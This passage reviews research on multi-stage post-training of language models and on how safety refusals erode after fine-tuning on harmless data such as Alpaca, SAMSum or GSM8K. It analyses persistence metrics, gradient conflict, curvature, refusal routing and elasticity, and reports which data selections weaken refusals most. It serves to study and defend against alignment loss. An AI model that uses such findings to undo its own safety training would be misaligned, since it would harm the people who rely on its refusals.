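Bhandari and colleagues ran two DPO stages in both orders on four data sets. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Each stage used the previous stage's model as its reference, with β = 0.3. The experiment therefore resembles penalised rewards with a moving reference, for which the exact theory predicts that the stages give the same result in either order but does not guarantee that the second preserves the effects of the first.

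HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human preference dataset, supplied up to 9,000 training pairs each for harmlessness and helpfulness. When harmlessness was trained first, its margin reached 0.925, then fell by 23.6% to 0.707 during helpfulness training. When helpfulness was trained first, its margin reached 0.731, then fell by 68.8% to 0.228 during harmlessness training. Relative preference accuracy on the first objective dropped from 67.0% to 61.4% when harmlessness came first and from 66.1% to 55.4% when helpfulness did, remaining above the neutral 50% in both cases.

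The final models are quite similar, although those two percentages suggest a strong dependence on order. Training for harmlessness first gives final margins of 0.707 for harmlessness and 0.283 for helpfulness, and training for helpfulness first gives 0.609 and 0.228. The largest gap between the orders is about 0.10, while the second stage removed 0.22 from one objective's margin and 0.50 from the other's.

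In the exact theory, the effects of successive tilts add in log-probability, so the margin after two stages should equal the sum of the margins that each stage produces alone. The table compares these two values for all four data sets to test this more precise prediction.

| Objective scored | Its own stage alone | The other stage alone | Sum | Both, own stage first | Both, own stage last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
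| HH-RLHF: harmlessness | 0.925 | −0.362 | 0.563 | 0.707 | 0.609 |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness | 0.731 | −0.508 | 0.223 | 0.228 | 0.283 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity | 4.048 | −0.363 | 3.685 | 3.776 | 3.780 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence | 0.925 | −0.005 | 0.920 | 0.720 | 1.023 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness | 14.071 | 1.318 | 15.389 | 16.930 | 13.184 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness | 0.622 | 0.761 | 1.383 | 1.230 | 1.575 |
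| UltraFeedback: instruction following | 8.195 | 6.152 | 14.347 | 15.114 | 15.745 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 5.331 | 7.471 | 12.802 | 13.114 | 13.572 |

All sixteen measured margins are within 27% of the sum. In all eight cases, the other stage's effect has the same sign when it is applied to the original model as when it is applied second. A developer could therefore learn the likely direction of the damage by first training the original model on the later stage alone.

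Additivity does not confirm all of the exact theory. Fewer than 1% of the HH-RLHF prompts appear in both halves, and for separate prompts the theory predicts that each stage leaves the other's margin at zero. The measured side effects were −0.362 and −0.508. Shared weights can cause such side effects while keeping the results nearly additive, because the sequence of stages affects the results only through second-order terms in the weight change.

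In experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback, a later training stage improved the behaviour trained earlier. Many of the harmlessness pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer, which gives a strong training signal. Helpfulness training on this dataset raised the harmless margin on its own, and raised it from 14.1 to 16.9 as a second stage. In UltraFeedback, honesty and instruction following each improved the other, as the covariance test predicts for properties that tend to occur together.

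The style experiment uses HelpSteer2, a dataset whose answers carry separate ratings for several qualities. From it, Bhandari and colleagues built about 2,200 training pairs that favour the more verbose answer and 1,900 that favour the more coherent one. Coherence training lowered the verbosity margin by 6.7%, from 4.048 to 3.776. Verbosity training lowered the coherence margin by 22.2%, from 0.925 to 0.720, although it had hardly changed that margin when applied to the original model. This is the clearest departure from additivity in the table. The experiment tests how two aspects of style affect each other and does not measure how style training affects safety.

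Individual pairs changed considerably in ways the averages don't show. To measure these changes, Bhandari and colleagues computed a second margin, the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. After harmlessness training on HH-RLHF, this margin rose for only 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs. It fell by an average of 0.093 in the quarter of pairs with the highest margins after the first stage, and did not change in the lowest quarter. In UltraFeedback, the highest quarter gained the most, by 0.81 in one training order and 1.03 in the other.

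Whether a preference appears to have survived can also depend on the measure. When coherence training followed verbosity training, the per-token margin rose for 60.9% of verbosity pairs even though the total margin fell. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpful margin nearly doubled, but the share of pairs with a positive margin dropped from 67.3% to 57.4%, which can happen when a few large gains raise the average while many pairs get worse.

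To look for a cause, Bhandari and colleagues measured the cosine between the second stage's gradient and that of the earlier objective. It stayed between −0.007 and 0.028, meaning the gradients were nearly at right angles, and the researchers conclude that direct opposition between gradients is probably not the main cause. These measurements are weak evidence for or against opposition. The researchers trained 84 million weights, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.0001, so −0.007 may not be negligible. They also took only five to eight measurements per run, against a single fixed batch of the earlier data.

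The design can separate whether training order changes the result from whether later training preserves earlier behaviour, because it covers both orders and scores both objectives throughout. But each sequence ran with a single seed, so the small gaps between orders may be noise. The margins also do not measure how often the model would comply with a harmful request.

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) started with a supervised version of Llama 3 that gave harmless answers 46.7% of the time. DPO for safety raised that to 90.4% but lowered the helpfulness win rate from 50% to 35.9%. DPO for helpfulness instead raised the win rate to 68.3% but lowered harmlessness to 30.0%. Each stage alone therefore damaged the other objective, as on HH-RLHF.

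They also compared sequential training with training on both kinds of data at once. With preference pairs selected from 16 sampled answers per prompt, both methods gave more than 99% harmless answers, but the helpfulness win rate was 39.6% for sequential training and 54.4% for joint training. Under the exact theory, with fixed rewards, training in two stages should give the same model as maximising both rewards together. The 15-point gap contradicts this, but it can't show whether reversing the order of the stages would change the result.

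### Preference stages for agents that use tools

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Plaut tested agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 simulated tasks. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky, so refusing harmful requests is only a small part of safety here. For example, one request asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin without naming the new dose, and a safe agent checks the records or asks instead of guessing.

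Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO and LoRA, using the previous stage's model as the reference. Each of three random splits used half of the tasks for training and half for testing. One AI judge scored the answers used to build the training pairs, and a different one scored the trained model, so that a model could not score well just by learning one judge's scoring patterns. Both scores run from 0 to 3. The table averages the published scores over the four models and two judges at β = 0.05.

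| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Plaut measures persistence by comparing a sequence with each of its stages alone:

persistence of safety = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness alone) / (safety after safety alone − safety after helpfulness alone).

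A value of 1 means helpfulness training had no effect on safety, and 0 means the model ended where helpfulness training alone would have left it. The average was 0.84 at both β = 0.05 and β = 0.1. When safety training came second, the corresponding figure for helpfulness was 0.11 at β = 0.05 and 0.04 at β = 0.1.

Much of the apparent conflict with the HH-RLHF experiment arises because the two studies measure loss differently. Bhandari and colleagues express a loss as a share of the margin that the first stage gained over the original model. Applying Plaut's formula to their margins gives (0.707 + 0.362)/(0.925 + 0.362) = 0.83 for harmlessness, almost the same as his 0.84. The formula gives 0.59 for helpfulness, so the studies' results differ more on how safety training affects helpfulness than on whether safety survives.

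The training method explains little of the remaining difference between the two studies. Both used DPO with LoRA, the same learning rate and a moving reference, and both included Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Plaut used a smaller β, which allows larger changes and would ordinarily make forgetting worse.

The task is a more plausible source of the difference. An agent can be both safe and helpful on a risky but legitimate request by gathering information before it acts, whereas the two aims conflict on a harmful request. Safety and helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated in Plaut's training data (R² = 0.01). Under the covariance test, modest training for helpfulness should therefore have little effect on safety, as he found. Training for safety should also have little effect on helpfulness, but safety training alone reduced it from 2.22 to 1.48. The test is meant for the answers that the model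 being trained gives to each task, while Plaut's figure pools the behaviour of many different models, so the figure may not apply to either stage.

How safe a model is at the start also matters. Plaut had planned to begin with safe models and erode their safety, but every open-weight model he tried acted too hastily, so he added the safety stage himself. Both of his stages used the same kind of task and format, whereas a developer's safety training and a customer's later data usually have much less in common. Plaut notes that experiments on chat models have repeatedly found that later fine-tuning weakens refusals, even when the data are harmless.

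A simpler explanation is that the helpfulness stage was weak, since a stage that changes little will preserve almost anything that precedes it. Plaut mentions this possibility and doubts it, but the averages give it some support. When the starting models were trained for helpfulness, their average helpfulness went from 2.22 to 2.21. Helpfulness training did have some effect after safety training, raising helpfulness by 0.14 and lowering safety by 0.15.

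The final scores fit the theory of penalised rewards well. The models trained in either order and the jointly trained model finish within 0.11 of one another on safety and 0.09 on helpfulness, as the theory predicts if the two rewards add. Plaut's design measures both scores for both orders, so it can test separately whether order changes the result and whether the second round preserves the effects of the first. The joint result is less certain than the others because it uses far fewer preference pairs.

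None of the trained models became both safe and highly helpful. Across all training configurations, changes in safety and helpfulness from the starting models had a negative linear relationship (R² = 0.77), and joint training fell on the same line. The training data contained examples that scored well on both, so the tasks themselves do not prevent a model from being safe and helpful.

### Supervised, reinforcement and distillation stages

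The experiments above vary what a stage teaches, but *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies the kind of training. It combines supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model supplies a training signal for every token. Distillation minimises the divergence D(student‖teacher). The main student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher. The score was average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, and safety was not measured.

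The student began at 18.9%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 38.5%, close to the teacher's 42.1%, but distillation then lowered it to 28.4%. Distillation alone brought the student to 29.2%, so the earlier reinforcement learning left no visible benefit. The student's divergence from the teacher kept shrinking during the drop, which means distillation was meeting its own objective.

Distillation resembles a reward stage with a fixed reference, because its objective contains the teacher but not the model from the earlier stage. As predicted for such a stage, it erases earlier training here. But the starting point can matter when training stops short of the optimum. After 75 steps of supervised training on the teacher's correct answers, distillation ended at 35.3%, six points higher than without those steps.

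Distillation followed by reinforcement learning scored between 38.5% and 43.1%, depending on when the first stage stopped, which is at least ten points above the reverse order. The comparison does not isolate the effect of order, because the preparatory and final stages used different sets of mathematics problems. It does show that a stage can raise a score and still prepare the model poorly for the next stage.

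In a related comparison that changed only the first training stage, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reached 33.4% to 36.8%, although the supervised models began reinforcement learning about as accurate as the distilled ones. The theory allows for this, because the optimum of a penalised reward depends on the whole starting distribution. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both score 50%, but a reward that multiplies the odds of a correct answer by nine leaves the first at 50% and raises the second to 90%. Acikgoz and colleagues did not establish whether their models differed in this way, but they found that the overall randomness of the answers, measured by entropy, could not explain the gap.

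### Predicting the better order

Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, tested a precise version of the idea that training is safer when data that helps a task comes after data that hurts it. They first generated eight types of question from a set of neuroscience papers and measured how much training on each type changed accuracy on every other. The resulting "transfer map" predicted well which mixtures of data would help a given task, and it was often asymmetric. On Qwen3-32B, for instance, replacing an average source with definitions raised accuracy by 5.3 points on questions that combine two pieces of evidence, but using those questions as a source lowered accuracy on definitions.

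In the order experiment, a model was trained on two types of question in consecutive blocks and tested on a third. Both orders used the same examples, number of steps and three seeds. Accuracy was predicted to be higher when the more helpful type came last, by half the difference between the two types' effects in the map.

The prediction worked for one pair of sources, definitions and critiques of research methods, with two-evidence questions as the target. Training on definitions last raised accuracy by 9.6 points on Qwen3-4B, against a predicted 8.3. The effect was similar on a smaller and a larger model. A constant learning rate increased the gain to 15.1 points, because the usual schedule weakens the last block by shrinking updates towards the end of training.

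Of the other four pairs, three showed effects that Siboni and Rostami could not distinguish from zero, and one showed an effect of 5.5 points in the opposite direction to the map's prediction. A further pair, which they had chosen as a control before measuring its transfer effects, also showed an effect opposite to the prediction. They conclude that the map does not in general predict the effect of order.

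The theory of shared weights suggests why. The map measures how much each source changes the target but, unlike the bracket, does not include how training on one source changes the gradient of the other. Siboni and Rostami did not compute brackets, so the experiment does not test this explanation directly.

Of these experiments, this one is the clearest test of whether training order affects the result, because only the order of the blocks changes and each order has three seeds. The published comparison doesn't show whether the model keeps what it learned in the first block, because it scores the model on a third task.

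## Safety lost after fine-tuning on harmless data

Under the exact theory, training a model on mathematics or dialogue summaries would leave its refusals of harmful requests unchanged. Researchers test this prediction by fine-tuning a safety-trained model on ordinary data and measuring its safety again. Because safety training always comes first, these experiments can show whether the safety constraint survives, but not whether the order of the stages matters.

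According to *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025), Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that training on about 100 pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers could undo a model's safety training. They found that even training on Alpaca, a popular collection of everyday instructions and answers, weakened it.

Hsiung's team measured the effect on a model whose safety data they controlled. They trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on 52,000 chat examples and on safe answers to 7,774 harmful prompts. A moderation model judged 3.3% of its answers to harmful requests unsafe. The figure was 32.3% after further fine-tuning on Alpaca and 29.7% after fine-tuning on SAMSum, a set of dialogues with summaries.

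A second model trained without the safety examples gave 55.3% unsafe answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 55.7% after SAMSum. Plaut's persistence formula, where 1 means no loss and 0 means complete loss, therefore gives 0.44 for Alpaca and 0.50 for SAMSum. With only 1,000 randomly chosen safety examples, persistence falls to −0.03 for Alpaca and 0.21 for SAMSum.

### Measurements on newer models

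In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found larger safety losses after much less training. They fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca examples and measured the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests. They also tracked scores on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model and measure | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
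|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attack success | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MMLU | 68.6% | 55.0% | 68.2% | 28.0% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, attack success | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MMLU | 74.3% | 69.7% | 74.2% | 50.6% | 71.7% |

Training all the weights on 100 examples took only 25 updates. Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent the loss. A version of the Llama model trained on 10,000 more refusals started with an attack success rate of 0%, but fine-tuning on the same 100 examples raised it to 59.6%.

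Alpaca covers all sorts of instructions, so mathematics problems are a cleaner test of training on unrelated prompts. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained two small chat models on 100 random school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. A judge model then scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 1.24 to 3.42 when they trained all its weights and to 3.63 with LoRA, which plainly contradicts the exact theory. Llama-3.2-3B's score rose from 1.11 to 1.38 when they trained all its weights but fell to 1.10 with LoRA. It was also 1.10 after LoRA training on SAMSum. These two LoRA results are exceptions to the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

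Longer training can also restore safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four models of 1 to 8 billion weights on five harmless data sets with LoRA and tested them after each of five passes through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and rarer after that. By the last pass, the two largest models were about as safe as at the start, one model of 4 billion weights was safer, and only the smallest was less safe on average. The last pass usually gave the best accuracy on the new task, so a developer would most likely keep the model from that pass.

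How much safety is lost therefore depends heavily on the model, the data, the training method and when training stops. Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 13 billion weights.

### Lost safety or lost ability

In Guo's experiment, the Llama model scored 28% on MMLU after full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, where guessing gives 25%. It had lost nearly all the ability that the test measures, so its attack success rate of 71% is weak evidence that it lost safety in particular. The LoRA version is stronger evidence because it lost three points on MMLU while its attack success rate rose from 6% to 45%.

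A damaged model can look less safe than it is, as with the single-letter replies that Llama Guard labelled unsafe. Vishnubhotla's team also measured perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns a low probability to a text. Among the versions of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, those with higher perplexity also received higher harmfulness ratings.

The same damage can make a model look safer under a different measure. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures. One counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no refusal phrase, and the other asks a judge how much harmful help the answer gives. If a model has stopped refusing but produces gibberish, the answer counts as a successful attack on the first measure and should score as nearly harmless on the second.

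Vishnubhotla's team argue that researchers should tune each stage for accuracy on its own task and report that accuracy alongside safety. Otherwise, a comparison between two training methods may only show that one damaged the model more.

### Seven explanations

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the loss, each with at least one prediction of its own.

| Explanation | Why refusals weaken | What it predicts |
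|---|---|---|
| Conflicting gradients | A few examples push the weights directly against refusal | Leaving those examples out keeps the model safe |
| Data similarity | The later data resemble the safety data | Safety data unlike the later data last longer |
| Curvature | Training starts in a harmless direction and bends towards sensitive ones | Little damage at first, then rapidly more |
| Disrupted routing | The last layers stop turning the recognition of harm into a refusal | Recognition survives and repair is cheap |
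| Elasticity | Further training lets the model return to its pretraining behaviour | Any later data move the model the same way |
| Alignment dynamics | Training lowers the probability of whatever the model already favours | Uniform refusals fade faster than varied ones |
| Safety offset learning | The model learns to answer harmless prompts that it used to refuse | Data that trigger no refusals do little damage |

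### Conflicting gradients and similar data

He et al. (2024) and Guan et al. (2025) traced the loss of safety to a minority of harmless examples whose gradients conflict with safety. He et al. rank examples by how closely their gradients resemble those of openly harmful ones.

Guo and colleagues used both teams' methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict and compared them with 100 random ones. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on each set.

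| Starting model | Random examples | Least conflict, He's method | Least conflict, Guan's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released chat model | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing low-conflict examples reduced the damage in five of the six comparisons, but every model still complied with more than half of the harmful requests, so a few high-conflict examples cannot be the whole cause. The experiment does not rule out a small conflict in every example, because the ranking only compares examples with each other, and even the lowest-ranked ones may slightly weaken refusal.

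The choice of examples can greatly affect how much safety is lost. In Springer's experiments, training all the weights of Llama-3.2-3B on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients most resembled those of harmful examples led to a harmfulness score of 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random examples. With LoRA, the difference disappeared (1.18 for the selected examples and 1.31 for the random ones).

Hsiung instead attributes the loss to the safety data. In this account, if the safety examples resemble the later task, the model learns to refuse only within a narrow range of inputs, and fine-tuning on the later task overwrites that behaviour. To test this, the team compared the internal representations of each safety example with those of each later example, then trained separate models on the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the later data, the 5,000 least similar and a random 5,000.

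| Model and later data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

The least similar safety data gave the fewest unsafe answers in all four rows, but the differences are modest. The scores mostly differ by multiples of a third of a percentage point, which implies about 300 test prompts and a sampling error of roughly four points for each difference. Part of the ten-point gap in the last row also existed before the later stage, when the 13B models already gave 16.7% unsafe answers on average with the most similar safety data and 10.3% with the least similar. When the later data were 100 harmful pairs, the 7B model with the least similar safety data gave slightly more unsafe answers, at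 69.7% against 67.0%.

Similarity thus affects how much safety a model loses, but most of the loss occurs even with dissimilar data. Hsiung and colleagues also found that similarity among the later examples had a strong effect. In the 7B model with the full safety data, training on 100 harmless Alpaca examples from one cluster of similar questions raised unsafe answers to 69.7%, compared with 64.0% after training on 100 openly harmful pairs.

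### Curvature and the Alignment Instability Condition

Springer's team argue that training could damage safety even if its first steps did not affect it. In a model with billions of weights, the gradient of an unrelated task should at first be almost perpendicular to any small set of directions that matter for safety. They argue that it does not stay perpendicular because it changes as the weights move.

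Let θ* be the weights after safety training and F the Fisher matrix there, computed on safety prompts. Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of the later stage's loss at θ*, and let P be the projection onto the directions in which F is largest. The *Alignment Instability Condition* has three parts:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** F has a few eigenvalues of at least λ, and the others add up to almost nothing. Safety depends on a small number of directions.
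2. **Initial orthogonality.** Pg is close to zero, so the first step hardly moves the weights in those directions.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The length of F^½PHg is at least γ, a positive number. The gradient turns towards the sensitive directions as training proceeds.

The growth of the safety loss follows in four steps, with t standing for the step size times the number of steps:

1. For small steps, gradient descent follows dθ/dt = −g(θ).
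2. Differentiating again gives d²θ/dt² = Hg at the start. Hence θ(t) − θ* = −tg + ½t²Hg, plus terms of order t³.
3. Projecting onto the sensitive directions removes the first term, because Pg is zero. The movement in those directions is ½t²PHg.
4. The safety loss is the KL divergence from the safety-trained model, which is half the squared length of F^½ times the movement. It is therefore at least ½(γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8, to leading order.

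The bending occurs even in a model with two weights, u and v, that both start at zero. Let the log-odds of a refusal be 2.2 + u, and let the later stage's loss be −v + uv. The initial gradient is (0, −1), so the first update raises v and does not change refusals. The gradient for u equals v, so once v is positive, further updates lower u. To leading order in training time t, v = t and u = −t²/2, and the safety loss is about 0.011t⁴.

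Springer's team offer this fourth-power law as an explanation of sudden safety failures, but the law describes the KL divergence. For small changes, that divergence grows as the square of the change in probabilities, so the drop in the refusal rate grows only as t². Doubling the number of steps multiplies the divergence by 16 and the drop in refusals by four.

The law also depends on the initial overlap being almost exactly zero. With an overlap of ε, the proof guarantees a movement of only γt²/2 − εt, which is negative until t exceeds 2ε/γ. Before that point, ordinary first-order damage, which makes the loss grow as t², can dominate.

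The experiments support the first condition. On 100 safe completions, the eigenvalues of the approximate Fisher matrix F fell off sharply in every layer shown. To connect this geometry with behaviour, Springer and colleagues computed an *overlap score*, ΔWᵀFΔW, where ΔW is the weight change caused by the later stage, and compared it with measured harmfulness for seven data sets.

When all the weights were trained, the score was high for openly harmful data and for two sets of bad medical and financial advice, and much lower for harmless data. It did not identify the Alpaca examples with harmful-looking gradients, which had done as much damage as the bad advice. The 100 mathematics problems also fit the score poorly, since they were among the harmless sets but made Qwen3-1.7B nearly as harmful (3.42) as the bad advice did (3.78 and 3.86).

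With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer's team suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which makes a Fisher matrix computed before training less reliable. They suggest a second-order score might be necessary, but computing one for a large model still takes too much compute.

The overlap score tests whether movement in sensitive directions is associated with lost safety, but not whether curvature caused the movement, because first-order conflict would raise the score in the same way. The team also did not plot the safety loss against the number of steps, which would have tested the fourth-power law directly. Although the score is described as a forecast, a developer can compute it only after training because it requires the finished weights.

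### The dispute over safety subspaces

The curvature account assumes that safety depends on a few directions in weight space. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions that affect only safety. For each of five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the main directions in which the weights changed between the base model and its aligned version. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions.

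The alignment directions made both mathematics training and harmful training more effective than random directions did. When the team trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers and removed the alignment directions from the update, harmfulness and mathematical ability both fell. The whole update from harmful training overlapped more with the one from mathematics training than with the alignment update it was undoing.

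Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four published methods for locating the weights responsible for safety. They ran each method with ten different sets of harmful prompts. If a model has one safety region, all ten runs should find it. For the methods that select single weights or neurons, between 28% and 72% of those found in at least one run were found in all ten. After the team removed those that also mattered for ordinary tasks, the share fell to between 14% and 37%. They could not reproduce the method that locates whole layers.

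These figures show more agreement than the team's conclusion suggests. When one method picked the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the ten runs shared 29% of their combined selection, whereas ten random selections of 1% would share almost nothing. The models seem to have a common core of weights that matter for safety, though much of it also matters for other abilities.

Neither study refutes the first part of the Alignment Instability Condition, which requires only that safety be sensitive to a few directions in the weights and allows other abilities to depend on the same ones. The findings are a bigger problem for the second part, which assumes that fine-tuning initially has no overlap with those directions. If useful training already moves the weights in directions that matter for safety, the initial overlap is not zero, and damage can begin immediately, even without curvature.

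One reply is that researchers have looked for a safety subspace in the wrong representation. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a larger number of simpler features. It proves that a safety subspace can be recovered from these features with arbitrarily small error, while searching the original representation leaves an error that cannot be eliminated. The proof assumes a model of language in which certain features are safety features by definition, so it shows how to find such a subspace if one exists. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) accepts that safety and general learning overlap in the ordinary weights and tries to separate them by rewriting the weights in a different form.

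### Disrupted routing

Guo's team propose that a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. Their evidence comes from Llama and Qwen models before and after training on 100 harmless examples.

The researchers computed a Fisher matrix for each part of the network, using refusals as the target answers. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix for one part of the final layer had grown 11.2-fold. The same measure for science questions had grown 1.2-fold. They conclude that fine-tuning makes fragile the path from recognising a harmful request to refusing it.

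However, the rise may be a symptom of lost refusals. Their version of the Fisher matrix averages squared gradients of the log-probability of a fixed refusal, and these gradients grow automatically as refusal becomes less likely. For a simple yes-no choice, the squared gradient is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusing, so it is 2,500 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.99. The concentration of the change in the last layers is more informative than its size.

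The researchers then converted the model's internal state after each layer into next-token scores. The scores for refusal words still rose through the later layers of the fine-tuned model, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and further. This is good evidence that some of the refusal signal survives fine-tuning.

They also copied internal states from one model to the other. Inserting the safety-trained model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal at the first token. The final-layer state almost completely determines the next token, so this method would give a similar result for almost any change in behaviour. That state also depends on what all the earlier layers computed, so the result does not show that the damage is in the final layer.

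Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after the 100-example stage, and 50 were enough after 5,000 examples. Starting each answer with an apology such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256. The apology adds no knowledge about safety, but it would make a refusal the natural continuation in most models. The ten safety examples might have taught the model to refuse too readily. The model mostly kept its general ability, but the benchmarks Guo's team report for it do not measure refusals of harmless requests.

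### Elasticity and alignment dynamics

Ji and colleagues attribute the loss to *elasticity*, a tendency of fine-tuned models to return to their pretraining behaviour under further training. Pretraining uses far more text than safety training does, so the model fits it more firmly. If this were the whole explanation, the content of the later data would hardly matter.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a similar pull from how supervised training works. Each update raises the probability of the token in the training data and lowers that of every other token in proportion to its current value. The most likely alternative answers therefore lose the most probability, and shared weights spread the effect to other prompts.

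Their formula tracks the share of answers with a desired property, which is E[f]. At each position in an answer, let s be the probability that the answer will end up aligned, aᵢ the probability of next token i among aligned answers, and bᵢ its probability among the rest. In the simplest case, the change is proportional to s(1 − s) times the sum of two terms:

rebound = −s Σ aᵢ² + (1 − s) Σ bᵢ²,

drive = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) pᵢ,

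where pᵢ is the frequency of token i in the new data. The driving term depends on what the new data teach. The rebound term depends only on the current model and is strongly negative when most answers are refusals that all begin alike.

For example, suppose 90% of answers are refusals and the rest have ten equally likely openings. If every refusal begins with the same token, the rebound is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If refusals also have ten equally likely openings, the rebound is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08.

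To test this, the team trained base models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed template to many styles, and then on Alpaca. The models started with equal safety rates, but those with more uniform refusals lost their safety faster. In the other direction, models trained to misbehave recovered after a few steps of training on good answers. This is weaker evidence for an internal pull, because the good answers directly taught the opposite behaviour.

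When the researchers repeated the safety training on models whose safety had fallen back to the same level, those with more safety training in their past relearned it faster. Elasticity alone does not explain this result. The earlier training had left an effect on the models that did not show up in their safety scores. The theory assumes that the way prompts influence one another stays roughly constant during training, and the researchers did not measure the two forces themselves.

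### Learning not to refuse

Chat models also refuse some harmless requests. Training a model to answer these requests reverses a refusal, as training on harmful answers would. *Safety Offset Learning* investigates when training on the harmless requests also makes the model answer harmful ones.

The effect occurs only when the model initially refuses many of the harmless examples and has no superficial rule by which it can fit them while leaving its other refusals alone. In one comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model at first refused 91% of one harmless training set and 94% of another. After training, the attack success rate was 69% for the first set and 5% for the second, which the model could fit using such a rule. Each condition was run only once, but the gap is far too wide to be ordinary noise.

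This is the only one of the seven accounts in which harmless prompts directly train the refusal behaviour. It suggests that counting harmful prompts in the later data is not a reliable way to tell whether two stages use separate prompts. Wang's team found comparatively modest damage from ordinary harmless data, and moderation tools flagged some examples in data sets that earlier work had treated as harmless.

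### Which explanations can hold together

Most of these accounts describe different parts of the same process. Gradients and curvature concern how the weights move, and routing concerns which computation that movement disturbs. Similarity, uniform refusals and reversed refusals concern which combinations of data cause the most damage. Conflicting gradients could be disrupting the routing, although Guo's team present the two as alternative explanations.

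The disagreement is over whether damage starts immediately. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly and measured how far its weights moved in the direction that training on harmful answers had shifted them. The weights moved quickly at first and then slowed, whereas curvature-driven movement should start slowly and speed up. The safety score did collapse late, falling only from 5 to 4 during the fast movement and then to below 1. This suggests that the model tolerates some movement before its behaviour changes, which would make a failure look sudden even without a fourth-power law. The comparison with Springer's theory is indirect because the direction they measured is not the theory's sensitive subspace.

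A more direct test would be to train the model for one step and then for two, at several small step sizes. First-order damage to the refusal rate appears after one step and is proportional to the step size, whereas damage from curvature appears only after the second step and is proportional to the square of the step size.

Existing results rule out the strictest versions of three accounts. Fine-tuning on low-conflict examples still severely weakened safety, so a few outliers cannot be the sole cause. On Qwen3-1.7B, training all the weights on 100 mathematics problems raised harmfulness to 3.42, while the SAMSum dialogues raised it to only 2.15, so the content of the later data matters more than a pure elasticity account predicts. A chat model is unlikely to refuse school mathematics, so reversed refusals probably don't explain why those problems made the model more harmful.

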